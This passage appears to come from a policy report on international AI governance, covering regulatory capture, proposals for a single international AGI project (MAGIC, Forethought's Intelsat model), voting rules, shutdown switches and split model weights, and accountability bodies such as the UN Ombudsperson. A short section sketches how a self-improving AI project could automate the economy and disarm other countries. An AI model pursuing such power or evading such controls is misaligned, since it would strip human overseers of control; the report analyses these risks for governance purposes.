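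A regulator will struggle to understand the technology without hiring people from AI companies, but if it hires many of them, it may come to share the companies' outlook, as the voting of former bankers on the Basel Committee suggests. Recruiting from universities only partly avoids this problem. Birhane and colleagues describe how technology companies pay academics through joint appointments, fund doctoral students and sponsor the main conferences on the harms of AI. The companies can benefit even if few of these researchers are dishonest, because the funding also affects which questions people study.

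Fast innovation increases the risk of capture because rules may need revising often, and each revision gives companies another chance to influence them. An AI treaty that required frequent changes to its training limit would give companies many more of these chances than a treaty like the NPT, whose main definitions have hardly changed since 1968.

### When companies ask for rules

The heads of AI companies have repeatedly asked for regulation, from OpenAI's proposal for an international agency in 2023 to the call for an American-led standards body at the G7 in 2026. Such requests look suspicious under Stigler's theory, especially requests for licensing, because a licence controls who may enter the market. If getting a licence cost $10 million, that would be 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but 20% for a start-up that earns $50 million.

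But the cost of a licence would favour large companies whoever had proposed it, so that advantage alone does not prove capture. A company might also want a rule for reasons that most people would share. For example, it may be willing to spend more on safety but unable to afford it while its rivals spend less. Wei and colleagues use the term capture only when the outcome harms the public, so by their definition a company that lobbies successfully for a good rule has not captured the regulator.

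People who complain of capture can have interests of their own. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* (2022) examined 41 rules and guidance documents from the American drug regulator. It found that groups involved in the same decision disagreed about whether the industry had captured the process, even when they defined capture the same way. It argues that the losing side is more likely to allege capture. Wei and colleagues suspect something similar in AI, where those warning of capture by the large companies have included Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups.

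A better test of a company's request for regulation is how it responds when a specific rule is proposed. In 2023, while OpenAI's Sam Altman was publicly calling for regulation, Time reported that the company had lobbied the EU to keep general-purpose models such as its own from automatically counting as high-risk. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that large technology companies have often used existing rules to their advantage instead of seeking new ones to keep rivals out. Most of the experts in the 2024 interviews feared weak regulation, or none, more than rules that protected the leading companies.

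A leading company that wanted to burden its smaller rivals would ask for a low compute threshold, so that they too would need a licence. According to one expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues, companies in Europe instead pushed for higher thresholds, so that the strictest rules would cover fewer models. That fits an attempt to avoid regulation much better than an attempt to use it against competitors.

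## Concentration of power and the single international AI project

Under some proposals, an international body would build the most advanced AI itself, and its members would forbid anyone else to do so. This combines ownership, the strongest power on the ladder, with a ban on rivals. There would be no leading companies left to capture a regulator, so the main worry becomes concentration of power, which is dangerous even if the officials are honest and competent.

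### A single laboratory

One early version is the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed that only one institution in the world should be allowed to train models above a set amount of computation. They suggested a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which MIRI's later draft treaty would ban training altogether. Governments would make cloud companies refuse larger jobs, keep a directory of advanced chips, and withhold chips from countries that stayed outside or broke the rules.

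MAGIC's scientists would start with models about as capable as the best ones from 2023 and look for designs that they could understand and prove safe. They would build more capable models only if they succeeded. The first products would be narrow scientific tools, such as ones for finding medicines, which all members would share.

The AI project's site might be in a neutral country such as Singapore, with no internet connection. Scientists would work in separate groups under close personal monitoring. They would face prison for revealing secrets and would promise not to do similar work after leaving. Hausenloy and colleagues cite as a precedent the Manhattan Project, which the United States kept secret from 1942 to 1946 although 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. But Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project sent details of the bomb to Moscow before the war ended.

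The same rules would make misconduct hard to expose. A scientist who saw MAGIC's leaders abusing the technology could go to prison for telling a newspaper, and no rival laboratory could confirm the story. Hausenloy and colleagues do not specify how member states would vote or who could dismiss the leaders. They set aside whether governments would agree to the plan, and admit that many research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one. Their compromise is a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories.

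### How votes changed at Intelsat

The research group Forethought has a more detailed plan, modelled on Intelsat, which ran the first worldwide network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts how the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964. The Americans had the technology to build the network alone, but they wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union in developing countries. COMSAT, a private company set up under American law, managed the system and hired other firms to build the satellites. By 1969 the network covered every continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

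Each member's votes depended on how much it used the system, which the founders first estimated from telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1%. Its share fell as other countries joined, but the agreement guaranteed it at least 50.5%, so it could always win an ordinary vote. On fourteen important matters it needed another 12.5 points from other members. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5, so the Europeans alone could delay these decisions but not block them permanently. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

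The Americans kept their promise to renegotiate. A new agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40% and took management away from COMSAT. Intelsat later lost business to regional satellite systems and fibre-optic cables, and its members privatised it in 2001.

Intelsat is evidence that a dominant state will sometimes give up a majority on schedule. But the United States expected its lead in satellites to shrink anyway, and cared most about the early choices. Forethought accepts that the United States may be less willing to make the same bargain if its lead in AI is growing. Intelsat's satellites also gave it no way to stop members from building their own.

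### Who would decide in an "Intelsat for AGI"

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a Forethought paper, applies the model to AI but warns that many of the details are probably wrong. The nine founders would be the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would not be a founder, because its absence might make China more willing to join later. Fewer than a tenth of the world's people live in the founding countries. Forethought calls this unjust but thinks it may be the only feasible way to stop one country from deciding everything.

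The project would hire one or more companies, such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than any that would happen otherwise. It would eventually aim to build superintelligence. Members could train their own models above 10²⁷ FLOP only with the project's permission, and only if inspectors could check that those models would not automate AI research. Countries outside the project that respected this limit would get a share of the profits and access to some of its models. Countries that broke it would lose all AI-related trade.

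Votes would follow ownership. The United States would own 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries that respected the limit, half split equally and half by population, and investors could buy the remaining 23%. If every country qualified, one with 1% of the world's people would own about 0.08%.

With 52%, the United States could win any vote that needs a simple majority. Major decisions would need two-thirds, so it would have to find at least 14.7 more points. The other eight founders have 15 between them, so a motion would pass with 67% if they all agreed. If they held equal shares and one refused, the total would be 65.1%, and the United States would need votes from countries that had bought shares.

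The first column below summarises Forethought's list of major decisions. The second gives examples of matters not on the list, so a simple majority would apparently decide them.

| Needs two-thirds | The United States could decide alone |
|---|---|
| Which company builds the AI | Whether a member may run a particular large training job |
| What the AI must value, including a ban on loyalty to one country or person | Where to set the 10²⁷ limit as algorithms improve |
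| When to release a model, or the file that would let anyone run it | Most spending |
| Which countries may join, and which outsiders have kept the rules | Daily management |
| Amending the treaty and enforcing it | Anything else not on the list |

The powers in the second column are substantial, since they would let Washington decide how far every other member's companies could go. The two-thirds rule also protects the United States, because the other owners have 48% between them and can never reach two-thirds without it. The United States could therefore veto any amendment, and could veto any penalty against itself unless the treaty barred members from voting on their own cases.

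Forethought's main text also requires two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree to major decisions. Any four allies could therefore block the United States, even though they might hold only 7.5% of the votes. The draft treaty in the appendix leaves this condition out, which could matter a great deal because companies can buy shares but cannot vote with them. If companies bought all of the 23% on sale, the American 52% of shares would become 67.5% of the votes (52/77), enough to make major decisions alone.

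Some of the protections are physical. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine founders would have access to switches that shut the centres down. The model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, would be encrypted and divided among the founders, and six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them.

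These measures should make it harder for the United States to build AGI with its allies and then seize it, but they have gaps. The chips normally need the unlocked weights to run a model, and half the chips would be on American soil. Forethought proposes dividing the weights only "if technically feasible". If each of the nine founders could use a shutdown switch alone, and each had a 2% chance a year of doing so by mistake, in anger or because of a hacker, the chance of at least one unnecessary shutdown would be 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17% a year. Requiring several founders to agree would prevent most of these shutdowns but slow the response to a real seizure.

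### Why critics fear a tyranny

Critics fear that a global body could become a tyranny that nobody could end, because it would have a monopoly on a decisive technology, its members could not leave, its own tools would help it enforce its rule, and it would have no rivals to correct its mistakes.

Bryan Caplan, an American economist, gives a careful version of the argument in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic. In a summary for the economics site Econlib (2005), he points out that the worst totalitarian regimes did not last long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives. Caplan thinks succession is the weak point. A regime that must keep up with rival countries has to let its future leaders learn about the outside world, and some of them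 lose faith in the system. Under a world government, there would be no outside world for them to learn about.

Caplan put the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last another thousand at 5%. He would lower this to 0.1% if the number of countries did not fall, and raise it to 25% if it fell to one. He admits that the numbers are guesses. The gap between 0.1% and 25% probably also exaggerates the danger of unification itself, because a world government may have arisen by conquest, and conquerors are more likely than most rulers to be tyrants. On Econlib (2008), Caplan worried that exaggerated fears of doom could become the reason for creating a world government, but said he had never lost a night's sleep over it.

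Peter Thiel, who cofounded the data-analysis company Palantir and has invested in AI, puts more weight on the fact that people could not leave a world state. In a 2024 interview with the Hoover Institution, he said such a state would be "a power with no check" and compared it to "East Germany with no escape". The American law professor Ilya Somin similarly argues for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet" by moving somewhere better.

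Thiel has since put the argument in religious terms. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, describes an essay in which Thiel and Sam Wolfe portray the Antichrist as a technocrat who wins power by promising safety and global coordination. In Thiel's account, AI safety researchers unwittingly help to build the institutions such a ruler would need. Lichtenberg objects that this Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel, and that nobody can debate the merits of a rule once its supporters are cast as agents of evil. Both objections are fair, but Thiel's business interests don't make the argument about exit wrong, and Caplan and Somin make the same argument without the theology.

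In the interview, Thiel was partly answering the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the best-known defender of strong global governance. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) argues that if an invention let small groups destroy cities, states would need extremely effective surveillance and a global authority able to make every state take part. Thiel replied that stopping people from building dangerous AI would mean monitoring "every keystroke everywhere". Bostrom does not conclude that the world should build such a system. He concedes to critics that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, political progress might end, because the government might never let anyone try an alternative.

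Other critics object to much milder controls. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that restricting who may have powerful AI concentrates it in a few hands and makes society less resilient. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) gives several reasons why merging projects would concentrate power. Rival developers are best able to expose each other's malpractice. Companies that compete for customers have to sell their best systems, which a monopoly could keep for itself. A single project would also work more closely with its government than any one of several would. Forethought's best guess in 2024 was that merging all Western projects would do more harm than good. Just over a year later it tentatively preferred an international project to the other feasible options, but still listed concentration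 of power among its main doubts.

### Whether members could leave

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys arms-control and environmental treaties. None had criteria for ending the whole agreement, but most had rules for a state to withdraw. For a limit on AI training, the paper recommends a fixed term, after which a new body would decide when members could safely relax the limit. A member could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. The fastest frontier data centres have taken about that long to build, so members would have time to respond if an outsider started catching up.

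A legal right to leave is worth much less if the project owns the technology. A country that left Forethought's project would lose its votes and its right to buy the best chips, and its fragment of the encrypted weights would be useless. If it then trained a large model of its own, it would also lose its AI trade. The United States could leave much more easily, since it would have half the data centres and probably the companies doing the work. The allies have most of their bargaining power at the start. Dutch machines and Japanese and South Korean supplies are hard to replace now, but Forethought notes that the United States could stop depending on them once it had its own chip industry or enough chips to build AGI.

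Under Forethought's proposal, members would have to replace the first agreement within five years of achieving AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. But the United States could refuse to accept a less favourable replacement, and it is unclear what would happen then. When Intelsat replaced its first agreement in 1973, the United States had little to gain by refusing, because the other members could have built satellites elsewhere.

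### Whether the project could impose its will

The record of existing bodies suggests that an international organisation is more likely to be too weak than too strong. The political scientist Julia Gray found in 2018 that nearly four in ten of the economic organisations she studied were "zombies", which still existed but made little progress towards their goals. The Biological Weapons Convention has a staff of four, and the IAEA could not keep its inspectors in Iran. This record is a good reason to doubt that an AI inspectorate would become a world government. Even a strict inspectorate could only report what it found, and it would have no advanced AI of its own.

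The reply is much less convincing for MAGIC or Forethought's project, because none of these weak bodies ever controlled a technology that governments could not do without. The nearest attempt, the American Baruch Plan of 1946, would have given an international authority control of all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it, so nobody knows how such an authority would have behaved.

Forethought's companion note on AGI and world government explains how the first AGI project might become a world government without anyone planning it. Its board would decide whose instructions the AI obeyed. If the AI then improved itself very quickly, the project might soon be able to automate almost the whole economy, raise its own army and disarm other countries. This would require fast, sustained progress confined to one project. If rivals stayed only a few months behind, or the project kept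 needing other countries' chips and electricity, its members could still restrain it. Forethought says it can't tell how fast or how concentrated the progress would be.

Forethought argues that an AI project run by several democracies would be safer than one run by a single democracy. If each of four leaders had a 20% chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy, and all four had to agree, the chance that they all would is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. This assumes that the leaders' ambitions are independent. If there were a 5% chance of a crisis that pushed all four towards authoritarianism together, the total would be at least 5%, about thirty times as high. The calculation also assumes that no country can act alone. Under the voting rules Forethought proposes, the United States could take many decisions alone, and for those the risk would stay at 20%.

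An international body would also have to put its laboratory in some country, and it would have no army to defend the site. The host country could send in troops, unless the body's AI had already become overwhelmingly powerful. At least at first, a powerful member therefore seems more likely to seize the project than international officials are to use it to take over the world.

### Who would notice a mistake

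A single project that chose the wrong safety method might not find out, because nobody else would be trying a different one. MAGIC would also judge the safety of the AI it built. This is a greater conflict of interest than the IAEA's, which promotes nuclear power but does not own the reactors it inspects. Separate laboratories would help only if their scientists could publish disagreements, which MAGIC's secrecy rules would make difficult.

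But rivals cause mistakes as well as correcting them. OpenAI reportedly continued the experiments that led to the attack on Hugging Face because it did not want to delay its commercial plans. A monopoly could stop for months while its scientists studied a problem. This is the best argument for MAGIC, but it holds only if the members agree to wait. If the United States and its allies ran the project without China, they would still have a rival to race.

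### One company or one state instead

Power would still be unevenly spread without an international project. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes an oligopoly in which five companies control the main AI models, because hardly anyone else can afford the computing power. A company that reached AGI first would answer mainly to its largest shareholders, although its government could take control.

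The US government might also run a single project itself. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that Congress create a board of technical experts with the power to stop new training runs, that staff have a protected channel for raising concerns, and that officials prepare for an attempted power grab from inside the project. These precautions are sensible, but they would all depend on one government continuing to respect them. Belfield warns that a national project would put a great deal of power in one government's hands, and that its leaders might use it to weaken their own democracy. He proposes instead a partnership between companies and the governments of the United States and its allies, which he expects to be less secure than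 a purely national project but more secure than a company alone.

Whether an international project would concentrate power depends on what it replaced. It would leave power more concentrated if the alternative were several well-regulated developers in different countries. Compared with an all-American project, it would leave power less concentrated, but only to the extent that US allies could block major decisions in practice.

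### The designs ranked by power

The table ranks the main designs from least to most powerful.

| Design | What the body could do | What would restrain it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate on the IAEA's model | Inspect data centres and report violations | Governments decide on any penalty |
| Trager's certifying body | Judge countries' AI laws, with a loss of trade for those that fail | Members impose the penalty; the United States and China could each block a decision |
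| Global version of the EU's AI Office | Fine companies and order them to change or withdraw models | Courts; no power outside its members' territory |
| MIRI's treaty body | Approve or halt training, restrict research and have chips switched off | A veto for the United States and for China |
| Forethought's project | Own the leading AI and decide who else may train large models | Two-thirds votes, divided weights and shutdown switches |
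| MAGIC | Own the only advanced AI, with a far lower limit for everyone else | The proposal does not specify |

Inspectors would learn more about AI companies than certifiers would, but certifiers rank higher because their findings would carry a penalty. MAGIC comes last because its limit would be a thousand times lower than Forethought's and its proposal includes fewer restraints. It might still be less dangerous than Forethought's project for some years, since it would deliberately hold back while Forethought's project built larger models than anyone else.

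The biggest difference in power is between MIRI's treaty body and Forethought's project. MIRI's officials could stop other people's AI, which might be oppressive and expensive, but they would not have a more capable AI to use against anyone. One exception is their right to ask for copies of models, so the treaty should allow them to run those copies only for testing.

Weaker designs could still make a monopoly easier to set up later, because a worldwide chip register, remote shutdown and trade penalties are the tools a project like MAGIC would use to enforce its ban. But without a register, governments could not find out whether one of them was secretly building its own project. A reasonable compromise would be to give the register to an agency that owns no large computers, and to let its powers lapse unless members renew them (see "Checks that keep an international regulator accountable").

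## Checks that keep an international regulator accountable

Making an agency's powers lapse unless its members renew them can stop an abuse before it happens. Other restraints apply only afterwards, when someone can demand an explanation and impose a penalty, though the prospect of a penalty may also deter officials in advance. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, use the word "accountability" only for these later restraints, and treat vetoes and divided powers as checks. A body that owned the most advanced AI would need strong checks as well as accountability, because there might be nobody able to punish it later.

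### Seven kinds of accountability

Grant and Keohane disagree with critics who call international organisations unaccountable. They conclude that these organisations answer mainly to powerful states, which may not be democracies themselves. They separate accountability to those who gave a body its power from accountability to those its decisions affect. A World Bank official, for example, has a boss, the Bank has a board of government representatives, and governments supply much of its money. People who live near a dam that the Bank finances have far less influence over the Bank.

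"Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics" lists seven kinds of accountability. The table's last column applies them to a treaty body that inspects AI companies or high-security laboratories.

| Kind | Who imposes it, and how | Example | Would the new body have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Superiors, by dismissing or demoting staff | The UN Secretary-General's authority over officials | Yes, through its director |
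| Supervisory | Member states, by limiting its powers or removing its head | The boards of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund | Yes, mainly to states with board seats or vetoes |
| Fiscal | Funders, by cutting its budget | Governments that withhold their UN dues | Yes, mainly to the largest payers |
| Legal | Courts, by annulling decisions or punishing officials | The International Criminal Court | Only if the treaty creates a court, or national courts review how governments carry out its decisions |
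| Market | Investors and customers, by taking their money elsewhere | Lenders who refused to finance developing countries during financial crises | No, unless it sold AI itself |
| Peer | Similar organisations, by withdrawing cooperation | An independent marine body's check of a Greenpeace claim | Partly, through national AI institutes and health agencies |
| Reputational | The public and other organisations, by losing respect for it | The cost to American influence of acting alone | Yes, but less where its evidence is secret |

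Peers can correct each other's mistakes. In 1995 Greenpeace said that Brent Spar, an oil installation Shell wanted to sink, contained 5,000 tons of oil. It later admitted that this was a large overestimate, and a marine body broadly confirmed Shell's much lower figure. National AI institutes could check an international inspectorate's tests in the same way if they had access to the same models.

Most of the accountability in the table's last column would be to governments, so a company, or a country with little influence, would need its own way to challenge a decision. The FATF has no independent body to hear appeals. A country on its grey list can comment on draft reports and argue its case to the reviewers, but the members who listed it also decide whether to remove it.

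### The sanctions list and the Kadi judgments

In October 2001 a UN Security Council committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as an associate of Osama bin Laden and al-Qaeda. Every UN member had to freeze his money. The EU did so by regulation, without telling him the reasons. In 2005 a lower EU court held that it had almost no power to review a measure that carried out a Security Council decision.

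The Court of Justice overturned that ruling on 3 September 2008. *The Court Annuls the Council Regulation Freezing Mr Kadi and Al Barakaat's Funds* (2008), the Court's press release, explains that the judges reviewed only the EU's own regulation and did not question the primacy of the UN resolution in international law. They accepted that a freeze must take effect without warning, since a person who knew it was coming could move the money. But the authorities had to give their grounds as soon as possible afterwards, so that the person could go to court. The judges annulled the regulation as it applied to Kadi but kept the freeze in place for up to three months to give the EU time to correct its procedure.

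The correction was mostly a formality. On 22 October the European Commission sent Kadi the UN's summary of reasons and gave him until 10 November to respond. He sent documents showing that Switzerland, Turkey and Albania had each declined to pursue a criminal investigation of him, and asked to see the evidence. The Commission relisted him 18 days after his reply. One of the UN's allegations, quoted in the later judgment (in the legal database BAILII), was that people "may have" planned an attack at a bank in which he was a shareholder. In 2010 the EU's General Court annulled the new listing too, because the Commission had treated the UN's findings as binding and made no real effort to answer his evidence.

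The Commission, the EU's Council of ministers and the UK appealed against the General Court's Kadi II judgment and lost on 18 July 2013. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court dismisses the appeals against the General Court's 'Kadi II' judgment* (2013), the burden of proof is on the authority, not the listed person, but one sufficient, well-founded reason is enough to uphold a listing. The judges thought most of the reasons against Kadi were specific enough for him to answer, but nobody had produced evidence for any of them. The Commission had only the UN's summary, according to European Sanctions' *The ECJ's judgment in Kadi II* (2013).

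The EU judges could cancel the European freeze, but they could not remove anyone from the UN list. In December 2009 the Security Council created an ombudsperson to review requests for removal. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson gathers information from the listed person and from governments, then recommends whether to keep the name on the list. The committee of governments still decides, but since 2011 a recommendation to remove someone takes effect after 60 days unless the whole committee agrees to reject it or a member takes the case to the Security Council. By 2024 the committee had never overturned a recommendation. Kadi came off the UN list in 2012, before his final victory in Luxembourg (FDD, *Europe's Top Court Rejects Sanctions Against Saudi Businessman*, 2013).

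By March 2025 the committee had decided 105 requests after a full review and granted 72, according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur* (2025). That share doesn't measure how much of the whole list was wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to apply, and the Ombudsperson asks whether a listing is justified now, not whether it was justified at the start. Still, few of those 72 requests would have had an independent review before 2009.

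The office is weaker than its record suggests. Its head worked on a consultant's contract that depended on the UN's budget, and a cash shortage forced him to cancel interviews in one case and delay that case by two months. He resigned in March 2025, with effect from October. The office covers only the list for al-Qaeda and Islamic State. People with political support may not need the office. Malta's Sanctions Monitoring Board reports in *ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Regime* that the Security Council itself removed Syria's new president from that list in 2025.

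### The World Bank's Inspection Panel

The World Bank lends to governments for projects that sometimes force people to move, such as the Sardar Sarovar dam in India. In 1992 an independent review found that the Bank had broken its own rules on resettlement and the environment on the project, and India gave up the rest of the loan the next year. In September 1993 the Bank's board created the Inspection Panel. Its three members serve one five-year term, can't have worked for the Bank in the previous two years, and may never work for it afterwards.

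Two or more people who say that a World Bank project has harmed them, or is likely to, can complain to the Bank's Inspection Panel without their government's support. The Bank's managers have 21 working days to reply. The Panel then advises the board whether to allow an investigation. If the board agrees, the Panel investigates and reports whether the Bank followed its own policies. The Panel can't halt a project, award compensation or judge the borrowing government. The managers propose remedies, and the board decides on them.

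Even so, complaints to the World Bank's Inspection Panel have changed projects. The first, in 1994, concerned the Arun III dam in Nepal, and the Bank's president withdrew support in 1995. In Uganda, residents complained that road workers had sexually abused local girls. The Bank cancelled its funding in 2015 and later tightened its rules for contractors. In 2020 the board added a mediation service and let the Panel check, in some cases, whether managers had kept their promises.

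A Chinese case shows the limit of this kind of pressure. In 2000 the World Bank's Inspection Panel found that a plan to resettle farmers on land that Tibetans considered theirs seriously breached the Bank's rules. China withdrew its funding request and said it would pay for the project with its own money, so the rules no longer applied. An AI agency would have the same problem with any country that could do without its help.

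A complaints office can get results without the power to give orders. In 63% of the inquiries that the European Ombudsman closed in 2025, the institution under inquiry settled the matter or agreed to at least a partial solution. But many of those complaints concern routine administration, which officials can fix easily.

For AI or biotechnology, the Panel's most useful feature is that harmed people can start a case themselves. A laboratory's neighbours, for example, could complain that inspectors had ignored their own safety rules. *From the AI Accountability Gap to a Global Accountability Infrastructure* (Venturini and Meira, 2026) proposes a permanent international mechanism for documenting harms from AI, with formal channels for evidence from affected communities, which would make complaints about AI easier to support. But a complaint needs someone who knows of the harm or can see it coming,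 so this system would be better at correcting a regulator's everyday mistakes than at preventing a sudden disaster.

### Tools against concentrated power

Under a double majority rule, a proposal must pass two counts. At the Global Environment Facility, which finances environmental projects, a proposal put to a formal vote needs support from 60% of the members and from members that provide 60% of the money. An AI body could count computing power instead of money. Suppose it had 40 members, with the United States holding 55% of the computing power, China 25% and the other 38 members 20%. If both thresholds were 60%, the United States and China would need at least 22 other members to pass a proposal. China could not block a proposal alone, because the other members would hold 75% of the computing power, but the United States could, because the others would hold only 45%.

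The double majority would therefore protect small countries from being ignored, but it would not end the American veto. Unlike votes weighted by ownership, as in Forethought's project, it would stop the United States from passing a rule on its own votes.

Another protection is to give advice, inspection and punishment to different bodies. Scientists would estimate the risks, inspectors would establish what a company had done, and governments or judges would choose the penalty. Inspectors would then have less chance to invent new offences to win a larger budget. The IAEA already separates inspection from punishment. The drawback is that violations may go unpunished, as in Syria's case, when the Security Council took no action on the agency's finding.

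Expiry dates force governments to reconsider a power they might otherwise leave in place for decades. In 2024 the Security Council renewed the Ombudsperson's mandate until June 2027, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734*. But an expiry date is dangerous if one state can veto renewal. Russia used its veto in March 2024 to end the UN panel of experts that monitored sanctions on North Korea. If each of five states had a 5% chance of vetoing any renewal, independently of the others, the chance of losing the body would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, at each renewal and about 72% over five renewals.

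For an AI agency, it would make sense to let the power to halt training expire but keep the chip register until a large majority voted to close it. The register would take years to rebuild, and a state that planned to cheat would have a strong reason to veto rebuilding it.

### Tools against capture

Money from industry is most dangerous when a company can withdraw it after an unwelcome decision. Governments could avoid this by collecting a levy on advanced chips and passing the money to the agency, because no company could stop paying without breaking tax law. But governments can also withhold money, as the Ombudsperson's cancelled interviews show, so the agency would need a reserve to cover a year or two of work.

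The WHO has gone further than most organisations in regulating its dealings with private actors. According to Daugirdas's *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance*, by 2012 the Gates Foundation was the WHO's second-largest contributor after the United States, and it earmarked nearly all its money for projects it had chosen. Developing countries led the push for rules, which the WHO adopted in 2016. Staff must assess conflicts of interest and list partners in a public register. They may not deal with the tobacco or arms industries, and they generally may not take money from a company for a project in which it has a direct commercial interest. Under a similar rule, OpenAI generally could not pay an AI agency to test its models.

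The WHO's rules don't ban earmarked donations from foundations, so a rich donor can still influence which diseases get attention. The rules also depend on government support. Daugirdas argues that states still control access and can shut private actors out again. The IMO's experience is less reassuring, because states there brought company staff into their own delegations.

Limits on moving between companies and the regulator require a harder compromise. The Inspection Panel's lifetime ban works because the World Bank is only one employer among many. Few AI specialists would accept a lifetime ban on working for any leading AI company, and the agency needs people who know how those companies work. It could ask recruits to sell their shares, keep them off cases about a former employer for several years, and pay them during a compulsory break before they return to industry. The votes of former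 bankers on the Basel Committee suggest that keeping people off cases about a former employer matters most. Advisers should also publish their interests when they give advice, which the WHO failed to arrange for its influenza advisers.

### Tools against technocracy

Experts should publish their reasons and separate the facts from the value judgments. For example, a scientific panel might estimate a 1% yearly chance of disaster under a particular limit on AI training, explain how it weighed lives against money, and include the views of members who disagreed. Readers could then see whether a stricter limit came from new evidence or from placing more value on safety.

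Court review makes a regulator follow its own rules and support its claims, but judges are no better qualified than scientists to choose an acceptable risk. International organisations usually have immunity from national courts. In 2019 the US Supreme Court narrowed that immunity in a case that Indian villagers brought against the World Bank Group over a power station, but lower courts still dismissed the case. An AI treaty would therefore need its own tribunal.

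The World Bank Group bars firms that commit fraud from contracts it finances, and a Sanctions Board hears the contested cases. Mondaq's *The World Bank Group Enforcement Trends and Insights from FY2025* reports that 39% of the parties the Board has sanctioned have since regained their eligibility. The Bank can exclude a company from these contracts without any government's help, but an AI agency acting alone could withdraw only what it controlled, such as a certificate.

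Citizens' assemblies could help a regulator make value judgements. Organisers choose ordinary people by lottery, let them question experts and ask for a recommendation. In Ireland, 99 citizens considered abortion in 2016 and 2017 and recommended ending the constitutional ban, which voters did in a 2018 referendum. An international assembly could recommend how much risk of disaster to accept, and scientists would work out what limit on AI training that implied.

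An assembly of 100 randomly chosen people would represent the world only roughly. If half of humanity would accept a risk, the share of members who would accept it would fall between about 40% and 60% about 19 times out of 20. A narrow majority would therefore mean little unless several assemblies agreed. Members are also unelected, and whoever picks the experts who brief them can influence the result. Keeping their recommendations advisory and requiring governments to reply in public would be safer. A Global Assembly on climate brought together 100 people by lottery in 2021, but no government had to answer it.

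### What the checks cost

Too many checks might keep a regulator from stopping a dangerous AI, and too few might let it abuse its power. The 272 experts surveyed by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* take both possibilities seriously. Over the next five years, even with practical safeguards, they on average put the chance of a catastrophe, such as a million deaths, above 10% for each of two risks, dangerous AI capabilities and concentration of power. These are averages of personal judgments, and there is no record of past catastrophes to test them against.

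Secrecy conflicts with almost every form of review. A thief could run an AI model using its stolen weights, and the genome of a dangerous virus could help someone make the virus. If each person with access has a 0.5% chance of leaking the secret each year, the yearly risk of a leak is about 2.5% with five people and 14% with 30. So there should be few reviewers, and they should see test results instead of weights or full sequences whenever the results are enough.

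The UN Ombudsperson has handled a similar problem fairly well. By September 2024 the office had 22 agreements or arrangements for access to classified information, according to its *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024). Since 2024, applicants have received the report on their case with only the sensitive passages removed. The Ombudsperson also considered publishing reports on people who had been taken off the sanctions list, but warned that governments might then share less intelligence.

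Careful review is also slow. Yassine Chekkouri applied to leave the sanctions list in June 2023 and came off it 14 months later, in August 2024. An AI agency that wanted to stop a training run would have to act first and face review afterwards, as the 2008 Kadi judgment allows with asset freezes.

Each extra vote also makes deadlock more likely. If a proposal has a 70% chance of passing each vote, and the votes are independent, it has a 49% chance of passing two and a 34% chance of passing three. Sometimes governments can't even fill a post. In February 2026 the president of the Security Council was signing letters for the al-Qaeda sanctions committee because the committee had no chair (UN Security Council, *Letter dated 3 February 2026 from the President of the Security Council*, 2026).

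The best protection against deadlock is to decide in advance what happens if nobody agrees. Under the 60-day rule, the name was removed if the committee made no decision. The OPCW uses the same method for challenge inspections, which go ahead unless a large majority objects. Treaty drafters could set a different default for each power, depending on whether wrongful action or wrongful delay would do more harm.

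Dividing power can also leave no one clearly responsible for a failure. After the IAEA reported Syria to the Security Council in 2011, the inspectors could say they had found the reactor, and the Board could say it had passed on the finding. Each permanent member of the Council could blame another for the inaction. Saeri and colleagues warn that even well-understood risks can persist when responsibility is too diffuse. Their experts gave AI developers and governments the most responsibility for reducing the risks, but thought users and the public were the most exposed to them. A treaty could make one body responsible for each step, set it a deadline, and require it to publish an explanation if it did nothing.

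### How a stop order could work

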